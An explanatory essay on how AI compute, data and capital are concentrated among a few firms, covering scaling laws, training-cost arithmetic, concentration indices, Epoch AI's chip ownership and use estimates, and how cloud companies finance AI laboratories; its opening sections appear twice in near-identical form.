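# Concentration of compute, data and capital in AI, and the funding of open-source and safety work

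## The inputs to AI development and how their concentration is measured

Developers build the most capable AI systems by training very large models on very large collections of text, images and code. Training uses many thousands of specialised chips at once and costs more than most organisations can raise. A handful of technology companies own most of those chips and supply much of the money, including to AI developers that are formally independent of them. Universities, start-ups, governments and charitable donors have tried to build or study advanced AI without resources on that scale. Some have brought researchers together to work on public computers, some have published models for anyone to download, and some have funded AI safety research. How concentrated control is becoming, and how much these outsiders have achieved, are factual questions whose answers depend considerably on what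 one measures.

### Compute, data and capital

"Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI models, and also the chips that supply it. Analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, which express an AI chip's power as a multiple of that of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. Data is the material a model learns from. Developers split text into tokens, pieces of roughly a word or less, and measure a data set by its number of tokens. Capital is the money that investors or a parent company provide, mostly before there is any revenue.

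Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, name talent rather than capital as the third input beside compute and data. The difference matters less than it seems, because firms use capital to hire skilled people as well as to buy the other inputs, and because, as Korinek and Vipra note, engineers tend to prefer employers who already have the chips. The inputs can also partly substitute for one another. A firm that runs short of human text can use compute to generate synthetic text for training. This substitution has limits, since a firm can't buy an archive whose owner refuses to sell, whatever its budget.

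### Why larger training runs have produced better models

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Models are usually scored by their loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

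In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss falls along smooth curves, known as power laws, as parameters, data or compute increase. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

L(C) = E + A / C^α

where C is the compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are positive constants fitted to experiments. For language models α is small. Suppose it were 0.05. Ten times the compute would then cut the part of the loss above the floor by only about 11 per cent, and halving that part would take about a million times the compute.

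Developers have kept increasing compute, even though large increases reduce loss only slightly, because small falls in loss have accompanied large gains in what models can usefully do. The relationship between compute and loss is also predictable, which, as Korinek and Vipra note, removes some of the uncertainty of a very large investment. They report that the leading laboratories multiplied the compute in their frontier models by about 4.1 every year over the fifteen years to 2024.

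The curves summarize experiments, and nobody has proved that they must continue. Their slope differs between settings, and their cause is unsettled. One possible cause is power laws in language itself, such as the way a few words account for most of what people write. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tested this by training small models on random walks through a random network, data that contain no power law. The loss still fell along a curve much closer to a power law than to an exponential curve. Besides scale, cleaner data and better algorithms also improve models.

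### Counting the arithmetic

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on real numbers). A rule of thumb gives the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur while the model makes its prediction, and about four occur while the training procedure works out how to correct the model.

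Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10^20, FLOP. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in about three and a half days. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, seventy times as much of each, takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 4,900 times the work, and the same chip would need more than 46 years. A thousand such chips could do it in about 17 days if they worked together without losing efficiency, which is why developers want so many in one place.

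The rule also shows why compute and data have to grow together. For a fixed budget, a developer can train a big model on little text or a small one on a lot. A common way to write the loss is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

with N for parameters and D for tokens. The term in N is the error from having too small a model, and the term in D is the error from having seen too little text. As *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) sets out, the developer's problem is to make this loss as small as possible while 6ND stays equal to the compute available. If the exponents a and b are about equal, the best choice is to raise N and D in step, so that a hundred times the compute goes into a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. A firm with endless chips and a fixed library therefore gets less and less out of the chips.

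The approximation assumes that training passes over the data once. It also leaves out some of the computation used to compare tokens with each other, which *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) treats separately. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number used per token.

A larger omission is the compute used outside the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. In 2025, about half of the company's compute went to inference, which means running finished models for users. The FLOP count of a published model is therefore a lower bound on the compute its developer needed, and is often well below the actual amount.

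### Why high fixed costs favour large firms

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into the cost of training the model, the much smaller cost of adapting it to particular uses, and the low cost of producing each answer. The training cost is fixed, whether the model has one customer or a hundred million. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing alone used to train Gemini Ultra, a 2023 Google model.

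In a hypothetical example, two developers each spend $500 million on training and $2 in running costs per million tokens of output. One sells a thousand trillion tokens, so its training cost is 50 cents per million tokens and its full cost is $2.50. The other sells a tenth as much, so its full cost is $7. If their models are equally good, the smaller firm cannot match the larger one's price without losing money. The same model can draft letters, check code and plan holidays, so a firm that already has one can enter each new line of business cheaply.

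Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one producer can serve more cheaply than several. OpenAI's GPT-4 then had a clear lead. Their November 2024 revision describes fierce competition. Sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking by users' votes, and Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

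I would not read this as refuting the economics, and the two authors still see a tendency towards concentration in the longer run.

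## The inputs to AI development and how their concentration is measured

Developers build the most capable AI systems by training large models on vast collections of text, images and code. Training occupies thousands of specialised chips and costs more than most organisations can raise. A few technology companies own most of these chips and supply much of the money, including to AI developers that are formally independent of them. Universities, start-ups, governments and charitable donors have tried to build or study advanced AI without resources on that scale. Some have pooled researchers on public machines, some have published models for anyone to download, and some have funded AI safety research. Assessments of how concentrated control is becoming, and of how much these other groups have achieved, depend a good deal on what one measures.

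### Compute, data and capital

"Compute" means the computing power that trains or runs AI models, and the chips that supply it. Analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, which express an AI chip's power as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. Data is the material a model learns from. Developers split text into tokens, pieces of roughly a word or less, and measure a data set by the number of tokens it holds. Capital is the money that investors or a parent company provide, mostly before any revenue arrives.

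Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, name talent rather than capital as the third input beside compute and data. The difference matters less than it seems, since firms use capital to hire skilled people and, as Korinek and Vipra point out, engineers tend to prefer employers who already have the chips. The inputs can also replace one another to some degree. A firm that runs short of human text can train on synthetic text written by a model, using compute in place of data. This substitution has limits, since even a firm with a large budget cannot buy an archive whose owner refuses to sell.

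### Why larger training runs have produced better models

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. The model is usually scored by its loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39, and raising that probability to one half would reduce the loss to about 0.69.

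In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss falls along smooth curves, power laws, as parameters, data or compute increase. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

L(C) = E + A / C^α

where C is the compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. For language models α is small. Suppose it were 0.05. Ten times the compute would then cut the part of the loss above the floor by only about 11 per cent, and halving that part would take about a million times the compute.

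Developers have kept scaling up despite the seemingly poor return because small falls in loss have gone together with large gains in what models can usefully do. The curve is also predictable, which Korinek and Vipra note removes some of the uncertainty from a very large investment. They report that the leading laboratories multiplied the compute in their frontier models by about 4.1 every year over the fifteen years to 2024.

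The curves summarize experiments, and nobody has proved that they must continue. Their slope varies between settings, and researchers disagree about what causes the curves. Power laws in language itself, such as the way a few words account for much of what people write, are one possible explanation, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) offers evidence that they cannot be the full one. In its experiments, small models learned from random walks through a random network, data that contains no power law, and a power law still fitted their loss better than an exponential curve. Besides scale, cleaner data and better algorithms also improve models.

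### Counting the arithmetic

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on real numbers). A rule of thumb gives the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making the model's prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to correct the model takes about four more operations.

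Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in about three and a half days. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, seventy times as much of each, takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. This is 4,900 times the work, and the same chip would need more than 46 years to do it. A thousand such chips could finish in about 17 days if they worked together without losing efficiency, which is why developers want so many in one place.

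The rule also shows why compute and data have to grow together. On a fixed budget, a developer can train a big model on little text or a small one on a lot. A common way to write the loss is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

with N for parameters and D for tokens. The term in N is the error from having too small a model, and the term in D is the error from having seen too little text. As *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) sets out, the developer's problem is to make this loss as small as possible while 6ND stays equal to the compute available. If the exponents a and b are about equal, the best choice is to raise N and D in step, so that a hundred times the compute goes into a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. A firm with endless chips and a fixed library therefore gets less and less out of the chips.

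The approximation assumes that training passes over the data once. It also leaves out some of the computation used to compare tokens with each other, which *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) treats separately. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of parameters used per token.

A larger omission is all the compute used outside the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. In 2025, about half of the company's compute went to inference, the running of finished models for users. A published model's FLOP count is therefore a lower bound on the compute its developer needed, and is often well below the actual amount.

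### Why high fixed costs favour large firms

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into the cost of training the model, the much smaller cost of adapting it to particular uses, and the low cost of producing each answer. The training cost is fixed, meaning it does not depend on how many customers the model has. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing alone used to train Gemini Ultra, a 2023 Google model.

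In a hypothetical case, two developers each spend $500 million on training and $2 in running costs per million tokens of output. One sells a thousand trillion tokens, so training adds 50 cents per million, for a full cost of $2.50. The other sells a tenth as much, and its full cost is $7. If their models are equally good, the larger firm can profit at prices that would lose the smaller one money. The same model can draft letters, check code and plan holidays, so a firm that already has one can enter new lines of business cheaply.

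This reasoning led Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, to expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead at the time. But in their November 2024 revision, they reported that 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking by users' votes, and that xAI, Elon Musk's company, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

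High fixed costs do keep out those who cannot pay them, but Musk could. Korinek and Vipra also report that many observers in 2024 believed the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their running costs. A firm selling at such prices recovers little or none of what it spent on training, so it can stay in the market only while someone keeps funding it. If anything, such competition makes access to capital more important.

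### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration adds up the shares of the few largest owners. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, squares every firm's percentage share and adds the squares. It is close to zero when there are many small firms and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. Here are both measures for three invented markets of five firms each.

| Invented market | Shares (%) | Largest three together | HHI |
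|---|---|---|---|
| Equal firms | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 60% | 2,000 |
| Two leaders | 30, 30, 20, 10, 10 | 80% | 2,400 |
| One giant | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 80% | 4,000 |

For the market with two leaders, the HHI is 900 + 900 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 2,400. The top-three share is the same in the market with one giant, but the HHI is higher there because squaring gives large firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, which is a little over four for the market with two leaders and two and a half for the market with one giant.

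The cruder measure has the practical advantage of requiring only the largest holdings and the total. For AI chips, these may be the only figures available, because outsiders have to estimate most holdings. The HHI strictly requires every share, though small shares hardly affect it. An unidentified 10 per cent of the total adds 100 points to the HHI if a single firm holds it and almost nothing if hundreds do.

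American competition authorities use the HHI to judge mergers. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is "highly concentrated", which includes a market of five equal firms. The threshold was 1,800 from 1982, rose to 2,500 in 2010, and has since returned to 1,800. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a single-author preprint, puts the HHI for paid access to language models at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026. It calls the later market "moderately concentrated", which is correct under the 2010 threshold but not the current one. The fall is more informative than the label, if Du's market shares are sound. The authorities set these thresholds for mergers between sellers, so the labels apply only loosely to a stock of chips.

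### Owners and users, inputs and products

A company can own chips that somebody else uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories get only part of their parent companies' enormous chip fleets. Epoch AI therefore covers only ownership in *AI Chip Owners* and estimates use separately.

Measuring chips by ownership or by use can change how concentrated the market appears. In the earlier example of a market with one giant, if the shares are of all chips, the HHI by ownership is 4,000. Suppose the giant rents a third of its chips to each of two laboratories that own none. Three organisations then use 20 per cent of the chips each and four use 10 per cent each, so the HHI by use is 1,600. Neither figure is the true one, because use determines who can train a large model this year, while ownership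 determines who could raise the rent or decline to renew the lease.

The market for a product can be competitive even when the inputs used to make it are concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies hold about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and Korinek and Vipra cite a 98 per cent share for Nvidia in the market for data-centre graphics chips, which alone implies an HHI above 9,600. The market for models looks much more competitive. The OECD, in *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models.

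These figures need caution because a count of developers does not measure their size, and OpenRouter does not capture people who use ChatGPT directly. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic. It warns that firms that own the chips, the cloud and a model can favour their own products, but says that whether concentration does harm depends on how the firms behave.

### Open models, safety research and the "funding gap"

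Developers can avoid the fixed cost if someone else pays it and gives away the resulting model. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes the data and code behind them. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. People disagree about which of these should be called "open", and Demirer and colleagues, like many others, use "open-source" even when only the weights are available.

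An outsider who has a model's weights can run and adapt it on far fewer chips than its training took. Several companies can also sell access to the same model, which pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Retracing how the model was made, or checking what it learned from, also requires the data and the code, and repeating the training requires the same compute again.

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), evaluation (testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). It is usually contrasted with capabilities work, which aims to make systems able to do more. The two overlap, because a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. Any total for safety spending therefore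 depends on what the person counting includes.

A "funding gap" in safety research can mean either a shortfall, where worthwhile projects exist that nobody is paying for, or a low ratio of the world's safety spending to its capabilities spending. Suppose, with invented figures, that good safety projects would cost $150 million this year, funders provide $120 million, and companies spend $60 billion on capabilities. The shortfall is $30 million and the ratio is 1 to 500. Another $30 million from donors would close the shortfall but raise the ratio only to 1 to 400. If companies halved their capabilities spending instead, the ratio would double to 1 to 250, but the shortfall would still be $30 million.

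A lopsided ratio doesn't prove that more money could be used well right away, since there may be too few trained researchers to spend it. Closing a funding shortfall also proves little about whether the field is big enough, because people choose what to propose partly based on what they think funders will support, and someone has to judge which proposals are worthwhile.

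## Who owns the world's AI chips, and who uses them

No public register records who owns the world's AI chips. The closest substitute is AI Chip Owners, a dataset in which the research institute Epoch AI estimates what the largest buyers have acquired since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the biggest operators of data centres (often called hyperscalers), owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, or around 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These figures imply a world total of about 20 million.

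### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI's estimate starts with sales. Nvidia, the largest supplier, reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but not how many chips of each model it sold. Epoch AI divides this revenue among models, mostly based on Nvidia's comments to investors, and uses estimated prices to calculate the number of chips. It compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025.

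Epoch AI then converts the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations each chip can do per second by the same figure for the H100. Google's TPUv7, an AI chip Google designed for itself, can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Assigning the chips to owners is harder, because Nvidia doesn't name its buyers. It tells investors only that large cloud companies account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half using estimates from outside analysts, who put Microsoft at about 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centres brought in about 88 per cent of the total, and Microsoft presumably bought little besides data-centre products, so its share of data-centre revenue was about 21 per cent.

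Company accounts provide a check. If Meta had kept its 2024 share of Nvidia's sales, 11 per cent, then Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025. This is hard to believe when AI was driving that spending, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent. It also adjusts for the lower prices that the biggest customers pay. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, their share of revenue understates their share of chips by a factor of

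(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

If h is one half and d is between 5 and 10 per cent, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. Microsoft, which accounted for 21 per cent of the revenue, therefore bought about 22 per cent of the chips.

The dataset's estimates for other chips are simpler. It assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon, and all Huawei chips to Chinese companies as a group. Its split of AMD's chips depends heavily on one research firm's figures for 2024. CoreWeave, the largest of the new cloud companies that specialise in AI, publishes the power capacity of its data centres, which was 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into about 497,000 working chips, or 781,000 H100-equivalents, and adds chips awaiting installation to reach 852,000. Renting out those chips at plausible prices would have brought in about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave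 reported.

Many of these inputs are uncertain, so the model repeatedly draws them at random from plausible ranges. The headline figure is the median result, and the published range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For Google's TPUs, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents and the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million.

### What the dataset leaves out

An H100-equivalent measures rated speed at one kind of arithmetic. It ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. The dataset also omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though both companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

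The dataset mostly counts a chip when the supplier books the sale. The buyer may be a company that assembles servers, and the chip may not start running until weeks or months later. The dataset also defines ownership loosely. It credits all of Colossus 2, a giant data centre in Memphis, to xAI, although outside investors own part of it.

Smuggling leaves a larger gap in the ownership figures. Chinese companies officially own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought Nvidia chips equivalent to 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, which would raise the Chinese share to between 6 and 13 per cent. Epoch AI now publishes this estimate as a separate category.

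### Two-thirds or 71 per cent

Published figures for the same five companies vary. The two-thirds share mentioned earlier comes from Epoch AI's newsletter, which put the share at about 60 per cent at the start of 2024. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported "more than 60%" on 10 April.

A double-counting error explains most of the difference. On 15 April, Epoch AI (2026) disclosed that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its category for other owners. This inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 per cent. Dividing the corrected shares of 71 and 63 per cent by 1.05 gives 67.6 and 60 per cent, which are almost exactly the newsletter's figures. "More than 60%" describes the same uncorrected estimate more loosely. The institute's announcement is dated 6 April but gives "over 70%", presumably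 because somebody updated it after the correction.

### A concentration index for chip owners

The published figures are enough to bound the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for chip ownership. They include holdings for Google, Meta (2.3 million H100-equivalents), CoreWeave and xAI (550,000). Subtracting Google's and Meta's shares from the hyperscalers' 71 per cent leaves 34.5 per cent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together.

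| Owner | Share of compute | Points in the HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 625 |
| Meta | 11.5% | 132 |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 34.5% | 397 to 715 |
| CoreWeave | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 2.8% | 8 |
| Everyone else | 21.9% | 0 to 94 |
| Total | 100% | about 1,180 to 1,590 |

The lower figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle assumes that the three companies own equal amounts. The higher one assumes that Microsoft owns as much as Google and that Amazon owns the rest. For everyone else, the higher figure assumes firms as large as CoreWeave, which is probably the sixth-largest owner. The true total is likely to be nearer the bottom of the range. Microsoft buys more than twice as many Nvidia chips as Amazon, but Amazon's own chips narrow the gap.

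Even the upper bound is below 1,800, the level above which American authorities call a market highly concentrated. The range is equivalent to six to nine owners with equal shares. Five companies own 71 per cent, but four of them have much smaller shares than Google. The result therefore depends heavily on Google's share. An error of three percentage points in that share would change Google's contribution by about 150 points, more than the owners outside the five contribute.

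The index doesn't measure how much power an owner has over others. It gives the same weight to chips that Meta uses to rank Instagram posts as to chips that Amazon rents to an AI developer with few alternatives. The rise in the five companies' combined share also doesn't prove that the index rose. For example, five firms with shares of 35, 7, 7, 7 and 7 per cent hold 63 per cent in total and add about 1,420 points to the index, whereas five firms with 14.2 per cent each hold 71 per cent but add only about 1,010.

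### Who uses the chips

OpenAI owns hardly any AI chips, but at the end of 2025 it probably used more than any other AI developer. These are Epoch AI's estimates for five American developers, in millions of H100-equivalents. Epoch uses the name SpaceXAI for xAI, which has merged with Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

| Developer | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
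| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of electrical power. Its capacity reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how many chips that much power could run, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales. A second estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, is 1.64 million chips, very close to the first.

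Anthropic's figure of 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, is less certain. It comes from a memo OpenAI sent to investors, and Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips, growth late in the year or an error in the memo could explain the mismatch.

Converting these numbers into shares of the world's compute requires an estimate of how many chips were running. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of operational compute and that the five developers together probably used less than half.

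The institute published that conclusion in May, before it had finished the estimates in the table. Those estimates add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the larger total but 51 per cent of the smaller. The share is therefore probably under half, though a long installation delay would push it above half.

The remaining compute has many uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes serving its own Gemini models to companies. Google and Meta also use large models to choose which advertisements and posts to show people. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and work on images, biology and robotics probably account for much of the rest.

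The users of AI chips can change much faster than the owners. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with around 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. A dataset of chip ownership would not show this change because xAI still owns the chips.

### Why the leading developers' share may rise

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI works through what would follow if OpenAI and Anthropic, with 20 per cent of the world's compute between them, both kept growing by a factor of four each year and the total by a factor of three. After t years their share would be

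20% × (4/3)^t

It would reach 40 per cent in about two and a half years and 80 per cent in just under five.

The projection is deliberately naive, but spending during 2026 has been consistent with its direction. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chips also provide more computing power per dollar over time, so computing capacity grows faster than spending. Across the industry, the capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

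Rising revenue lets OpenAI and Anthropic outbid other users for AI chips, although long-term contracts tie up much of the existing capacity. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers the two companies the most likely cause. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their computing capacity can grow only as fast as manufacturers produce new ones, unless AI capital spending, already approaching $1 trillion a year, accelerates sharply.

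### How large the training runs are

A developer's total compute does not show how large its training runs are. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in frontier runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, but it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. It also says that a laboratory with 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

One can at least calculate what a fleet would allow. Suppose that OpenAI had given a tenth of its chips at the end of 2025 to one run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that they had sustained 30 per cent of their rated speed. An H100's rating is 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, so the run would have taken

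174,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 million ≈ 9 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about 1,500 times the compute in the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters. The tenth of the fleet, the 100 days and the 30 per cent are all assumptions. Doubling the share of the fleet would double the result, and using slower, more precise arithmetic would lower it. Anyone estimating a closed model's training compute from its developer's hardware has to guess these numbers, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

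### Nvidia and its competitors

Chip supply is much more concentrated than chip ownership. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65.5 per cent of the capacity shipped by the five main suppliers, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. These shares give an HHI of about 4,800, three to four times the figure for owners. Korinek and Vipra cite a much higher share for Nvidia, 98 per cent, because their figure covers only graphics chips, which exclude Google's and Amazon's designs.

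Google long kept its TPUs for its own use and for cloud customers who rented them, but it has now begun to sell them. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million, and Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and supplies them, disclosed $21 billion of orders from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is two-thirds of what Nvidia shipped at the end of 2025, though Nvidia has grown since.

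CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, claims the newest TPU equals or surpasses Nvidia's Vera Rubin chip. He is selling the product, so the claim needs independent tests. Nvidia's chips remain the most popular choice among companies that rent AI computing, and one industry analyst says Google itself has to buy large numbers of them because it cannot get enough TPUs.

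Competition from Google's and Amazon's chips has so far made ownership more concentrated. The five hyperscalers own around 60 per cent of the compute from Nvidia chips but 71 per cent of all AI compute, largely because Google and Amazon kept the chips they designed. Nvidia has a commercial reason to spread ownership more widely. According to Epoch AI, it invests in new cloud companies partly to stop a few powerful buyers from dominating its market.

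### Whether the concentration will last

The increase from 63 to 71 per cent covers only eight quarters. The series starts in 2024 because the dataset tracks TPUs only from 2023, and totals based on less than a year of purchases are unstable. A longer record covers the split between companies and public institutions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. This makes a return to mainly public ownership look unlikely, but it doesn't show which companies will own the chips.

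The five companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity may have slipped in the latest quarter of data. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the three months to January 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the five companies accounted for 53 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in that quarter. If they received the corresponding share of Nvidia's shipments, adjusted for their discount, and every chip from Google, Amazon and AMD, they took about 68 per cent of the new capacity, compared with 71 per cent of the existing stock. Their share would continue to fall slowly if later quarters were similar. But one quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and the surge in TPU shipments during 2026 could easily reverse it if Google kept most of those chips.

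New cloud companies have grown quickly. CoreWeave had 53,000 chips at the end of 2023 and roughly ten times as many two years later. Nvidia earned about 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025 from projects that foreign governments support, which it markets as "sovereign AI". Companies rather than states seem to own most of these projects. These new owners make it easier for a customer to avoid the hyperscalers, but many of their chips serve the same organisations, since OpenAI and Meta both rent from CoreWeave and Microsoft rents capacity from new cloud companies to supply its own customers.

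Purchases by the developers themselves could change ownership more. Broadcom's target for Anthropic in 2026 is 1 gigawatt of TPUs, which Epoch AI converts into roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic's estimated use or CoreWeave's holdings at the end of 2025. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* describes plans for 5 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic in 2027, another 10 in 2028, and more than 5 gigawatts of custom chips for OpenAI in Broadcom's 2028 financial year.

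If Broadcom delivers even half of this, the hyperscalers' share could peak at 71 per cent. But the chips would belong to two companies that already use more of the world's compute than almost anyone else, so the falling share would be poor evidence that control of AI was spreading.

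## How large firms finance the AI laboratories

AI developers can order chips by the gigawatt only because investors have given them enormous sums, and several of the biggest investors are companies that sell them computing and can afford to invest. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) of about $410 billion in 2025. They planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. At that rate, the four companies would spend roughly every six weeks as much as Anthropic raised in its November 2026 stock market listing, which brought in $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

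By January 2025 Microsoft, Amazon and Google had put more than $20 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By comparison, the accounting firm EY had expected venture capitalists to invest about $12 billion in generative AI worldwide during 2024. The FTC figure covers several years rather than one, but the two developers still received far more from three companies than a typical start-up could hope to raise.

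### How a cloud-for-equity deal works

A cloud-for-equity deal combines an investment with a sales contract. A cloud provider invests in an AI developer in exchange for shares, or notes that it can later convert into shares. The developer commits to buying a minimum amount of computing from the provider over several years. It pays for this computing partly with the invested money, and the provider records the payments as revenue. The provider usually gains other rights, such as a share of the developer's sales or a licence to use its models.

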